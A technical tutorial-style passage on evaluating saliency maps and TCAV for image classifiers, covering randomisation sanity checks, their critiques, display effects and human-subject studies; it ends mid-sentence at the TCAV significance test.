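The neural network in the horse study had a fault that was harder to see. It accepted only square pictures, so the others needed padding at the borders. The padding on aeroplane pictures was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as evidence of an aeroplane. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. They found it with SpRAy, a program that shrinks the maps to a common size and groups similar ones for a person to review. Changing the padding then strongly affected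 the network's output. On the horse pictures, SpRAy separated the Fisher vector model's maps into four groups: horses with riders, tags in upright pictures, tags in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding scenery.

### Comparing maps from trained and untrained networks

These successes required maps that reflected the model. Chaszczewicz observes in *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) that researchers at first compared gradient-based methods mainly by how their maps looked. Newer methods produced cleaner maps, which could mean that they explained the network better, but a method that only traced the outlines of objects would also produce clean maps.

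Adebayo and colleagues designed two tests to distinguish these possibilities. In the weight test, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones and made a new map for the same picture. In one version, they started at the output layer and randomised each layer in turn until no learned weights remained. In another, they randomised only one layer at a time and kept the learned weights in the rest.

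In the label test, researchers shuffled the labels of the training pictures and trained a new network until it got more than 95% of them right. The network could do this only by memorising the pictures, and it did no better than chance on new ones. A map that explains what a network has learned about the connection between pictures and labels should change substantially in both tests.

For the weight test, they used Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and randomised it in 17 stages. They also used smaller networks trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and Fashion MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The label test used only the smaller networks. They measured the similarity between maps in four ways:

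- the rank correlation of the pixel scores with their signs
- the rank correlation of the absolute scores
- structural similarity (SSIM), which compares local patterns of brightness
- the correlation between the directions of the edges in the two maps

To calibrate the measures, they compared real maps with random noise, which gave values close to 0 on all four.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, as did Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies Guided Backpropagation by Grad-CAM. In the weight test, the maps from these two methods hardly changed, however many layers were random. In the label test, the Guided Backpropagation maps changed visibly but still highlighted most of the digit. Adebayo and colleagues also applied Guided Backpropagation to an X-ray from a competition to estimate children's ages from their bones. The maps from the trained network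 and a completely random one were virtually indistinguishable, so a doctor who saw only one map could not tell which network it came from.

With Integrated Gradients and Gradient times Input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the rank correlation of the absolute scores stayed high. But when signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. A person looking only at the brightness of each pixel would have missed this change.

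Grad-CAM's result also depends on the similarity measure. Its maps for Inception v3 kept about as much structural similarity to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This may be because Grad-CAM's maps are coarse and smooth, so any two of them have a lot in common.

### Why an edge map looks right

In a photograph of one animal against a plain background, most of the edges belong to the animal. An edge detector will therefore highlight the ears, eyes and legs, the parts a person would expect to matter. A viewer who sees an outlined beak next to the label "bird" assumes that the network used the beak, but the outline would look just as convincing if the network had relied on the sky. Adebayo and colleagues describe this as a risk of confirmation bias.

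"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" uses a very small network to show how an untrained model can produce an edge map. The network has one filter, a small grid of weights that it applies at every position in the picture. At each position, it multiplies the pixels by the weights, adds up the results and sets negative totals to zero. The output is the sum over all positions. The gradient for a pixel depends only on which nearby positions have positive totals. In a uniform region, all the totals are equal, so every pixel has the same gradient. The gradient can vary only where the brightness changes.

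For example, take part of a long row of pixels and the arbitrary filter $(2, -1, -2)$:

| Quantity | Values along the row |
|---|---|
| Brightness | 5, 5, 5, 5, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Total before negative values become zero | −5, −5, −5, 3, 7, −1, −1, −1 |
| Gradient | 0, 0, 2, 1, −3, −2, 0, 0 |

The gradient marks the edge even though the network has learned nothing. Adebayo and colleagues tentatively suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks. But plain gradients passed their tests on deep networks, so the small example can't be the whole explanation.

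Gradient times Input produces outlines for another reason. The background pixels of an MNIST picture are exactly 0, so their scores are 0 whatever the gradient is, and the digit stands out. Integrated Gradients has the same property when its reference is black. When Adebayo and colleagues multiplied pictures by random numbers instead of a gradient, the structure of the pictures still dominated the results.

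Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018), in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, analysed Guided Backpropagation mathematically, beginning with a network that has one layer of random filters, a ReLU and a final layer of random weights. Let $y$ be a small patch of the picture, $w$ a filter and $V$ the weight connecting that filter's unit to the chosen class. Guided Backpropagation builds its map by adding up only the filters whose unit is active ($w \cdot y > 0$) and whose $V$ is positive.

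A random filter that responds positively to a patch tends to resemble it slightly. The average of many such filters therefore points in the direction of the patch. If all the weights are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $c^2$, the average contribution is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,V)\; w\; \mathbf{1}(w \cdot y > 0)\big] = \frac{c^2}{2\pi}\,\frac{y}{\lVert y \rVert}$$

Putting the patches back together gives an approximate copy of the picture. The right-hand side is the same for every class, so the map is too. Plain gradients use $V$ instead of $\max(0,V)$. Since $V$ averages 0, the contributions cancel and leave noise.

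The copy is good only if there are enough filters, and smaller patches need fewer. For 3 by 3 colour patches, about 1,000 filters are enough to bring the error below 0.1. When each unit in a random network was connected to the whole picture, Guided Backpropagation produced only noise, even with 4,096 units.

This proof doesn't cover trained networks. For those, Nie and colleagues argue that the convolutional layers let through only some patches, such as those that contain edges, so the map is a partial copy of the picture. To test this, they used VGG-16 to make maps for two randomly chosen classes for each of 10,000 ImageNet pictures. The two maps differed far more with plain gradients than with Guided Backpropagation. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that the network labelled it "busby", a type of fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a lot, but the Guided Backpropagation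 map stayed almost the same. Even if a map outlines the panda clearly, it can't explain why the network chose a class if it barely depends on that class.

### Objections to the randomisation tests

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of pictures can distort the weight test. An MNIST picture contains only a digit, so a correct map for a trained network should highlight the digit. A random network may also respond mainly to the digit, so even a perfect explanation method could produce similar maps for the two networks. The same concern applies to the label test, because a network that memorises shuffled labels still has to tell the pictures apart by their digits.

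They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should use part of the image that a random network would not be expected to favour. In one task, the network had to detect whether the bottom half of a digit was missing. In another, each picture combined two ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the photograph from a particular group of classes determined the label. A network fine-tuned on these pairs reached about 77% accuracy. In the example they show, Guided Backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the fine-tuned network, but highlighted both photographs for a random network and for one that had not been fine-tuned. Plain gradients showed the same pattern.

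Both methods therefore passed, and Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the test may be too weak to show which is better. Their evidence is a set of example maps that look clearly different, so it also depends on visual judgement. It is more reliable than usual, though, because they knew from the design of the tasks which object mattered.

These results are compatible with the mathematical account of Guided Backpropagation. Training on the pairs could make the convolutional layers pass the espresso and block the baboon. The map would then depend on training, even if it looked much the same for every class. Similarly, when Nie and colleagues kept VGG-16's trained convolutional layers and randomised the layers above them, the Guided Backpropagation map stayed almost the same as for the fully trained network. It therefore reflected some learned weights, but not those that turn detected patterns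 into a decision.

Yona and Greenfeld show that a failed test doesn't prove a method useless, but this is little help to someone inspecting ordinary photographs, many of which show a single centred object. If a trained and an untrained network produce similar maps for such a photograph, the viewer learns little about the trained network from its map, whether the method or the photograph caused the similarity.

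Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object to using the weight test to rank methods. They found that Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP did poorly on the weight test but clearly beat plain gradients, Gradient times Input and Integrated Gradients on an ablation test. The ablation test replaced the 30 highest-scoring regions of each picture with blurred copies.

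One cause of the conflict is that the weight test rewards noise. The formula for structural similarity includes the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of matching patches in the two maps, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated noise, the covariance is about 0 and so is the whole factor. That counts as the best possible result, so a program that ignored the network and drew random dots would get a nearly perfect score. Plain gradients tend to be noisy in deep networks, which may partly explain why they do well.

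Another cause is that randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers unchanged. If these layers don't respond to the grass in a photograph, the output can't depend on the grass, whatever the weights above, so a faithful map should leave the grass out both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues also prove that strongly active units will probably still contribute most to the next layer after that layer's weights are randomised.

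Some networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. ResNet-34 has them, and when Binder and colleagues randomised one of its late layers, the class logits remained correlated with the original ones and the LRP map barely changed. A faithful map should change little in this case, because the network still behaved much as before.

These arguments are strongest when only some of the layers are random. They don't account for the X-ray example, in which no learned weights remained. The ablation result is also weak evidence for Guided Backpropagation. Blurring removes fine detail, so a map that marked detailed regions might do well on the test without depending on the network. Testing an edge detector the same way would show how much of the advantage comes from marking detail.

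Binder and colleagues suggest two possible repairs, measuring changes only in the parts of the picture to which the intact layers respond and excluding the part of the explanation that passes through skip connections. They acknowledge that both are hard to define for networks in general. For now, they recommend using the weight test only to check whether randomisation has an effect, not to compare methods that pass.

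A method passes the weight test if its map changes when the learned weights are removed, but the map may still highlight the wrong pixels. If the method uses random numbers, the change may not even come from the weights, so the tester should run it twice on the intact network to see how much its maps vary anyway. A method fails if its maps for the trained and untrained networks are too similar by the measure used. This is a good reason not to rely on it for pictures like those tested, but it might still work on others.

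### How display settings change what people see

The way a saliency map is displayed can affect the result for Integrated Gradients. If the software colours each pixel by its absolute score, evidence for and against the class looks the same, and randomising the top layers appears to change little. The change is visible if positive and negative scores have different colours. Binder and colleagues note that Sundararajan and Taly argued in 2018 that Integrated Gradients passes the weight test if the comparison includes signs.

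Zhao, Li and Berger (2023), in *Graphical Perception of Saliency-based Model Explanations*, studied how display settings affected 90 people's judgments of saliency maps. Each participant judged 60 Grad-CAM maps, all in the same format: heatmaps, contour lines, or masks that show only the pixels above a threshold. For each map, they saw nine versions with different thresholds or ranges of values and selected all those that captured the object well.

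The type of display had no significant effect by itself, but as a map's overlap with the object increased, the number of versions that people accepted rose faster for heatmaps and contours than for masks. For example, one participant accepted six heatmap versions of a map of a polar bear, while another accepted only three masks of the same map. The masks split the bear into two pieces. In the heatmaps, a darker area connected the pieces, and the participant who saw them seems to have accepted that area as part of the bear.

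On average, people also accepted more of the nine versions when the map spread beyond the object (3.59) than when it covered only part of it (2.41). For contours and masks, they preferred higher thresholds when the map spread too far, because higher thresholds shrink the highlighted area. A researcher who adjusts the threshold separately for each picture can therefore make a map seem to fit the object better than it does.

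The study used a single colour scheme, so it doesn't show how the choice of colours affects people. Zhao and colleagues also chose maps whose fit to the object was unclear, where the display was most likely to make a difference. They asked whether the map matched the object, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness.

Scaling can also mislead people. If the software stretches every map to cover the full range of colours, a map whose highest score is 0.001 looks as vivid as one whose highest score is 0.9. Someone who wants to hide what a network relies on can also manipulate its maps so that nothing looks wrong.

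### A protocol for inspecting maps

Inspectors should first write down what they expect to see and what would count against it. The prediction "the network uses the horse" is too vague, because almost any map that touches the horse would seem to confirm it. A better prediction is that the highest-scoring tenth of the pixels will lie mostly on the horse in at least 16 of 20 pictures. Inspectors should also name at least one alternative, such as the corners or the background, and describe how the map would look if the network relied on that instead.

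Inspectors should draw pictures at random from the class they want to study, because hand-picked examples tend to be those with the most attractive maps. The sample should include pictures that the network gets wrong. A small sample can miss faults. If a fifth of the pictures contain a tag, a random sample of five has a 33% chance of containing no tagged pictures, while a sample of 20 has a 1% chance. If an artefact appears in one picture in a hundred, an inspector needs 299 pictures for a 95% chance of including at least one with the artefact. Few people can examine that many maps carefully, so a program such as SpRAy should group them first.

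The inspector should choose the display settings before seeing the results and use the same settings for every picture. These settings include the colour scale, the range of values, any threshold or smoothing, and whether negative scores have their own colour. The original picture should appear next to the map, without an overlay, so that the picture's outlines don't seem to belong to the map. Repeating the inspection with a second set of settings shows whether the conclusion depends on the first.

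As the random control, a colleague makes a decoy map for each picture, using the same method on a copy of the network with all its weights randomized. The colleague then shuffles the real and decoy maps and removes their labels, and the inspector describes what each map suggests about the network. If the inspector finds the same "reasons" in the decoys as in the real maps, those reasons come from the picture or the method and not from anything the network has learned.

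The inspector can also try to pick the real map from each pair. With 20 pairs, someone who is guessing has about a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right. But success shows only that the maps differ visibly. For example, plain gradients from a random network may look like noise, which makes the decoys easy to spot even if the inspector misunderstands the real maps. A harder decoy is a map from a network trained on shuffled labels, or a map of the same picture for a different class. Inspectors can also practise on a network with a planted shortcut, then check whether they were right.

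If a conclusion survives, the inspector should use it to predict the network's output on new pictures, then test that prediction. For example, if the inspector thinks that a network relies on a tag, they should remove the tag from pictures that have one and add it to pictures that don't, then do the same with an unrelated patch of the same size. If the tag changes the answer and the other patch doesn't, the inspector has evidence that the network relies on the tag, and that evidence doesn't depend on how the map looked.

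## Measuring whether people can use the maps

Even if one inspector can tell real maps from decoys, another may not be able to. To find out whether a kind of map helps people in general, researchers give many people the same task and compare how well it is done by those who see the maps and those who don't.

Some of these studies ask people whether they like an explanation, or whether they trust the model after seeing it. These questions have no right answer, so people can rate a false map as highly as a true one. Other studies ask people to predict the model's output or to find out whether the model is faulty, and their answers can be checked against what the model does. If people do better at these tasks with maps than without, they have learned something about the model.

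People's scores depend on their own skill as well as the quality of the map. A correct map might highlight the edge of a leaf, but a viewer who doesn't notice that the edge is toothed learns nothing from it. Another viewer may recognise the plant and guess the model's answer whatever the map shows. So a poor score doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful, and a good score counts in its favour only if people without the map do worse.

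People can also get a task right without learning much about the model. In *MorphoSHAP* (2026), 43 people saw a heatmap and the part of the picture it selected, then named the object. A program that outlined objects without using any classifier would do well on this test. In *Conversational Explanations* (2025), people used explanations to pick the most accurate of three models that made the same decisions on five pictures. The researchers had chosen pictures for which the more accurate models had more reasonable explanations, so anyone who picked the model with the most plausible map would be right.

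*Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026) describes a better question. Its 200 participants looked at pictures containing at least two objects and guessed which object each map was for. If maps looked the same for every class, as Guided Backpropagation's nearly do, people could do no better than chance. A right answer shows only that the map depends on the class, not that it marks the pixels the model used.

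### What ratings can establish

Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026), in *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, compared maps from three networks. The first had ordinary training. The second had adversarial training, which uses pictures altered slightly to cause mistakes. The third had adversarial training and an added block that blurs its internal feature maps. The participants were 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. Each saw plain gradient maps from all three networks for 20 pictures, without knowing which network a map came from, and rated from 1 to 5 whether the map gave enough information to understand the decision (sufficiency) and whether they trusted the classification.

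The table lists these ratings alongside the maps' scores on ROAD (the ablation test that hides the mask) and the networks' accuracy on unaltered pictures. Higher is better in every row.

| | Ordinary | Adversarial | Adversarial with blurring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency rating | 2.08 | 2.99 | 3.33 |
| Trust rating | 2.02 | 3.08 | 3.14 |
| ROAD score, Fashion MNIST | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
| ROAD score, CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
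| Accuracy, Fashion MNIST | 89.9% | 79.9% | 80.3% |
| Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | 90.9% | 80.5% | 80.8% |

The differences in ratings are far too large to be due to chance. When the students saw all three maps side by side, 58% chose the one from the network with blurring as the easiest to understand. This is good evidence that people with relevant training prefer cleaner maps. The students' comments suggest they preferred the maps from the network with blurring because they found them clear and a good match for the object. They often called the ordinary network's maps "too noisy" and those from adversarial training alone "sharper but incomplete".

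But the ablation scores hardly changed, while the ratings rose by a point. Trust in the classifications also rose by a point, although the more trusted networks made about twice as many mistakes on unaltered pictures. Those networks resist deliberate attacks much better (54% accuracy against 5% on CIFAR-10), which is a reason to trust them in some settings. But the students couldn't have learned this from a gradient map. Each column also describes a different network, so the ordinary network's noisy maps may be accurate.

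### Looking for a faulty model

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) asked 54 people to act as quality testers for an imaginary company selling animal classifiers. The testers saw pictures of four dog breeds at a time, with the model's predictions and maps made by plain gradients, SmoothGrad or Integrated Gradients. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and gave a reason. One model was sound, while the others relied on backgrounds, had been trained on wrong labels, had random weights in the top layer, or were shown breeds they had not been trained on.

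The testers gave the sound model median ratings of 4, 4 and 3 for the three kinds of map. They rejected the model trained on wrong labels, with medians of 1, 2 and 1, but the overwhelming majority said they did so because its predictions were wrong. The predictions also led them to reject the model with random weights and the one tested on unfamiliar breeds.

Testers were sensible to rely on the predictions in at least one of these cases, since they lost little by ignoring the maps. In a separate experiment with a classifier of birds and dogs, Adebayo and colleagues found that a picture's map looked much the same whether the network had trained on the right or the wrong label for that picture.

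The model that relied on backgrounds is the more interesting case because it can give the right label for a bad reason. In the experiment with birds and dogs, the maps revealed this fault by giving importance to the background. Most testers also noticed that the maps didn't highlight what they expected. Yet their median ratings of the model were 2, 2 and 3, and some of them still recommended it. With Integrated Gradients, the faulty model got the same median as the sound one. People seem to have noticed the sign of a fault without being sure what it meant.

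The main results compare kinds of map and kinds of fault, not people with and without maps, so they don't measure how much the maps helped. A tester's recommendation also depends on how strict the tester is. Adebayo and colleagues point out that people may have used the predictions because they could judge dog breeds themselves, and that they might rely more on maps in a field they know nothing about.

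### Telling correct predictions from mistakes

People who work with a classifier often need to know whether to accept a particular answer. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, gave this task to 320 lay people, with at least 30 in each condition. Everyone saw a picture, the network's label and its confidence score, and decided whether the label was correct. Some saw nothing else. The others also saw one of four aids:

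- a Grad-CAM map
- a map from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for a small region that keeps the class score high
- a map from an object detector that highlights the main object and has no access to the classifier
- the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class (nearest neighbours)

A third of the test pictures had correct labels, a third had wrong ones, and a third were adversarial pictures, altered to make the network fail. The table gives the average share of correct decisions.

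| Aid | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score only | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Object detector | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, how well people did would not differ significantly between the three kinds of heatmap, but they did better with nearest neighbours than with Grad-CAM or the object detector. On dog breeds, which lay people find hard, they did significantly worse with Extremal Perturbation or nearest neighbours than with the confidence score alone.

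The heatmaps look more useful if the results are weighted by how often each kind of ordinary picture occurs in ImageNet. Accepting every label above a fixed confidence threshold was right 80.8% of the time, and people with only the confidence score were right 84.8% of the time. People with heatmaps beat the threshold by 6 to 8 points. But this range includes the object detector's heatmaps, so the gain doesn't show that people had learned anything about the classifier. It also doesn't show that Grad-CAM was wrong, because the object detector's map may be close to the correct one if the network usually relies on the main object.

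Nguyen and colleagues also compared people's accuracy with three automatic scores for the maps. The highest correlation was 0.22, for Grad-CAM on ImageNet, and the others were close to zero. All three scores measure how well a map matches a box that people drew around the object, so the result is evidence against judging maps by such boxes, but not for or against deletion curves. A small follow-up with machine learning experts had no unaided group. The five experts using Grad-CAM averaged 68.0%, and the six using nearest neighbours averaged 76.7%.

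In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) ran 19 studies of four explanation methods, with 50 people in each study. In one task, people saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was right. When shown Grad-CAM maps of bird photographs, they accepted 72.4% of the correct predictions and 67.2% of the incorrect ones. The maps seem to have made most predictions look convincing.

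In another task, people saw four possible classes for a picture, each with its own map but no name. They picked the class they thought was correct, and also the one they thought the network had chosen. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The results for Grad-CAM were:

| Pictures | What people had to find | Network was right | Network was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | Correct class | 71.2% | 26.4% |
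| Birds | Network's choice | 69.2% | 53.6% |
| ImageNet | Correct class | 51.2% | 30.0% |
| ImageNet | Network's choice | 48.0% | 35.6% |

When the network misclassified a bird, people identified the class it had predicted about twice as often as they would have by guessing, but they did no better than guessing at identifying the correct class. The maps therefore carried information about what the network had predicted, but little about whether the prediction was correct. Even a faithful map would often have this limitation. If a network confuses two species because of their wings, a faithful map highlights the wing, and nothing about the map looks wrong.

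The same study shows how much can depend on the viewer. It tested BagNet, a network that makes a heatmap for every class, adds up the values in each and chooses the class with the highest total. Anyone who could add up the colours accurately would therefore always find the network's choice. With bird photographs, people identified it 50.4% of the time when the network was right and 30.0% when it was wrong.

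People still valued the explanations. They wanted a model without them to be 6.2 percentage points more accurate before they would prefer it for low-risk uses, and 10.9 points for high-risk uses.

### Learning to predict the model

In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021) tested whether people could learn a model's rules from its maps. They recruited 1,150 people online and analysed data from about 240 for each of three tasks, roughly 30 per condition. Each person completed three rounds of studying five pictures with the model's answers, then predicting its answers for seven new pictures. Some people saw maps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests, because a map that merely encoded the answer would have let people score perfectly without learning the rules.

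One group saw no maps. Another saw sham maps, made by a program that marks eye-catching parts of a picture without using the model. The usefulness of a kind of map is then

$$\mathrm{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy of people who studied with the maps}}{\text{accuracy of people who studied without them}}$$

combined over the three sessions. A value of 1 means that the maps made no difference. The tasks were a husky-or-wolf classifier that relied on the background, a classifier of two plant families from their leaves, and an ImageNet classifier that often confused kit foxes with red foxes. For the animals, half the examples were pictures the model got wrong, so recognising the animal was no help in predicting its answer. An asterisk marks results significantly better than no maps.

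| Maps | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sham | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Plain gradients | 1.06 | 1.13* | 1.00 |
| Gradient times Input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.15 | 1.11* | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20* | 1.13* | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22* | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34* | 1.10 | 0.90 |

This is the best evidence that saliency maps can inform people. Average accuracy on the husky-or-wolf task rose from 62% without maps to 82% with Grad-CAM, and sham maps produced no such gain. The experiment also included the comparison group missing from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin's study of the same kind of fault. On the leaves task, the gains were smaller and the methods performed too similarly to rank. Sham maps did not reduce performance on leaves and reduced it only slightly on the other tasks, although Colin and colleagues say that sham maps made people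 worse.

None of the maps helped with the foxes. Colin and colleagues suggest this is because a map shows which part of an image the model uses, but not which feature of that part matters. Snow and grass are easy to tell apart once a map highlights the background. But if a map highlights a fox's ear, the viewer still doesn't know whether the model uses its shape, size or colour. In support of this, they found that maps were less useful when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike. The explanation is plausible but not established, because the study had only three tasks, which differ in many other ways.

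They also compared usefulness with deletion scores and found a weak and, if anything, negative relationship. Some of the maps that did best on deletion were among the least useful to people. Faithfulness may still matter, because the comparison covers only six methods, deletion scores change with the replacement value, and the methods differ in how complicated their maps look. People could easily find a faithful but cluttered map less useful than a slightly less faithful one that they can read.

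Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difficulty in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by varying only how correct the maps were. They simulated a classifier of time series (graphs of a value over time), so they knew exactly which part of each graph decided the classifier's answer. Their 200 participants saw highlighted regions that overlapped with the true one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, the participants predicted 20 more answers with the maps still visible.

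People predicted less accurately with maps that were 70% or 55% correct than with fully correct maps, but no worse at 55% than at 70%, and the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. So correctness affects how well people predict, though small improvements may not help. Even with fully correct maps, only some people predicted well above chance, and some who predicted well described the wrong pattern when Baer and colleagues asked what the classifier used. People's ratings of their own understanding correlated with their accuracy only when the maps were fully correct. This is a problem for studies that rely on such ratings, because nobody knows in advance which maps are fully correct.

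Other recent studies show gains from explanations that go beyond a single saliency map. *VisionLogic* (Geng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) used Colin and colleagues' procedure with 465 people to test explanations that name recurring visual patterns and check them by blurring parts of the picture. People predicted the model's answers significantly better with these than with two earlier concept methods, ACE and CRAFT, on huskies and wolves and on otters and beavers, but not on foxes. On otters and beavers, people without any explanation already reached 92% accuracy by the last session, leaving little room for improvement.

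Weak evidence also suggests that saliency maps can add to other explanations. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025), experts who had concept explanations were right 75% of the time, and those who also had saliency maps were right 81.7% of the time. A one-tailed test gave a p-value of 0.09, so the difference could well be due to chance.

### Designing a fair study

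A fair study needs at least three groups: people with no map, people with a sham map and people with the real one. Each person should be in only one group, because anyone who does the task twice may improve with practice. The sham should look as polished as the real map but contain no information about the model. A map from an object detector is a good sham if the model relies on the background. If the model relies on the object, the detector's map will be nearly correct, so a map of the same picture from a network with random weights would be better.

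The task must have an answer that the researchers know and that people can't work out without the maps. To test whether people can predict the model's output, the model should be wrong on half the pictures. To test whether they can find a fault, the sound and faulty models should give the same predictions on the pictures shown. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes a version of this test in which people choose between two models with similar measured accuracy, only one of which has a fault. Researchers can hide the maps during the test to measure what people have learned about the model, or show them to measure whether people can read a map, though the map may then give away the answer.

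Researchers should record people's confidence as well as their accuracy, since a map that raises only confidence does harm. In the HIVE study of Grad-CAM on birds, people's average confidence was 2.9 for the model's correct predictions and 2.8 for its incorrect ones, so confidence barely indicated which predictions were right. Researchers should also report people's accuracy separately for correct and incorrect predictions. At the acceptance rates in that study, people judging a classifier that is right 80% of the time would decide correctly about 64% of the time, compared with 80% for someone who accepted every prediction without looking.

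Finally, researchers should fix the number of participants before they start. If individual accuracies have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, then to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $\delta$ between two groups at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people. In Nguyen and colleagues' ImageNet study, $\sigma$ was about 8 percentage points for people who saw only the confidence score. With 30 people per group, a study like that can reliably detect a difference of about 6 points. Detecting 3 points takes about 120 per group, and more if the study makes several comparisons. Adding people doesn't make up for having few pictures, because a result from 20 pictures may depend on which 20 they were. Baer and colleagues registered their hypotheses, sample size and analysis before collecting data. Such a plan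 should also state which participants the researchers will exclude, because choosing whom to drop after seeing the answers can create a difference where none exists.

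## Computing a TCAV score

*Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) points out that even a faithful saliency map shows where a network focused, but not what it focused on. Colin and colleagues suspected that this was why maps didn't help people with the foxes. With TCAV, the user names a feature, such as stripes, and then measures whether a class score responds to it.

### From example pictures to a score

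The procedure from Kim and colleagues has six steps:

1. Collect a concept set, such as pictures of striped things, and a set of random pictures.
2. Choose a layer of the network and record its activations for both sets.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations.
4. Take the vector at right angles to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept side, and scale it to length 1. This is the concept activation vector (CAV).
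5. For each picture of the class, such as each zebra photograph, compute how fast the class logit would change if the activations moved along the CAV.
6. Count the share of pictures for which this rate is positive.

Let $f_l(x)$ be the activations of layer $l$ for picture $x$, and let $h_{l,k}$ be the rest of the network, which turns those activations into the logit for class $k$. If $v$ is the CAV for concept $C$, the rate in step 5 is the directional derivative

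$$S_{C,k,l}(x) = \lim_{\epsilon \to 0} \frac{h_{l,k}(f_l(x)+\epsilon v) - h_{l,k}(f_l(x))}{\epsilon} = \nabla h_{l,k}(f_l(x)) \cdot v$$

If the class has $n$ pictures and the derivative is positive for $n_+$ of them, the TCAV score is

$$\mathrm{TCAV}_{C,k,l} = \frac{n_+}{n}$$

A score of 0.8 for "striped" and "zebra" means that a small move towards "striped" would raise the zebra logit for 80% of the zebra pictures, not that stripes account for 80% of the decision. A zero derivative is treated the same as a negative derivative, so a picture whose class score has levelled off lowers the TCAV score.

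Tutorials differ in how many pictures they use or suggest. LIT's *Performing Global Model Analysis with TCAV*, a tutorial for an interactive tool from Google, suggests at least 15 examples per concept. Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model*, a tutorial for a software library, uses 120 pictures for each concept and each random set, plus 50 separate zebra photographs.

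LIT usually recommends the layer closest to the output, but a layer can be too close. If only a linear step separates it from the logit, the gradient is the same for every picture, so the derivatives along any CAV all have the same sign and its score is 0 or 1. Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, note this effect and recommend testing several layers.

### A worked example

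Suppose a layer has two units and the class has five pictures. For each picture, the table shows the gradient of the class logit and the logit's derivative along each of two possible CAVs.

| Gradient | Derivative with CAV (0.6, 0.8) | Derivative with CAV (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| (0, −1) | −0.8 | −0.6 |
| (1, −0.5) | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| (−1, 1) | 0.2 | −0.2 |
| (2, −1) | 0.4 | 1.0 |
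| **TCAV score** | **0.8** | **0.6** |
| Average derivative | 0.12 | 0.30 |

The first derivative in the fourth row, for example, is $-1 \times 0.6 + 1 \times 0.8 = 0.2$. Four of the five derivatives are positive with the first CAV, so the score is 0.8.

The two CAVs are nearly the same: their cosine is 0.96, so the angle between them is about 16 degrees. A different set of random pictures could cause a shift of that size. Li points out in *Detecting Concepts* that the sign of the derivative depends only on whether the angle between the gradient and the CAV is less than 90 degrees. For the fourth picture, this angle goes from 82 to 98 degrees, which changes the sign and lowers the score to 0.6.

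The average derivative rises from 0.12 to 0.30 at the same time. The TCAV score doesn't track this average because it counts the signs of the derivatives and ignores their size. If the second gradient were (0, −10) instead of (0, −1), its derivative with the first CAV would be −8 and the average for that CAV would fall from 0.12 to −1.32, but the TCAV score would still be 0.8.

TCAV counts signs because, as Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) explain in *Best of both worlds*, the derivatives have no fixed scale, so nobody knows in advance what counts as a large one. Captum reports both a sign count and a magnitude, and its zebra results show that the two can behave differently. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, "striped" had a sign count of 1.0 with each of two random sets, but its magnitude was 2.20 with one and 1.08 with the other.

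A higher score means that the influence has the same direction in more of the examples, not that the influence is larger. LIT displays each score as a bar, and a longer bar is wrongly described in LIT as a greater influence.

### The significance test

Because even a random set of pictures produces a CAV, Kim and colleagues repeat the calculation many times, typically 500. They keep the same concept set but train each CAV against a new random set. If the resulting scores have mean $\bar{T}$ and standard deviation $s$ over $R$ runs, a two-sided t-test compares the mean with 0.5:

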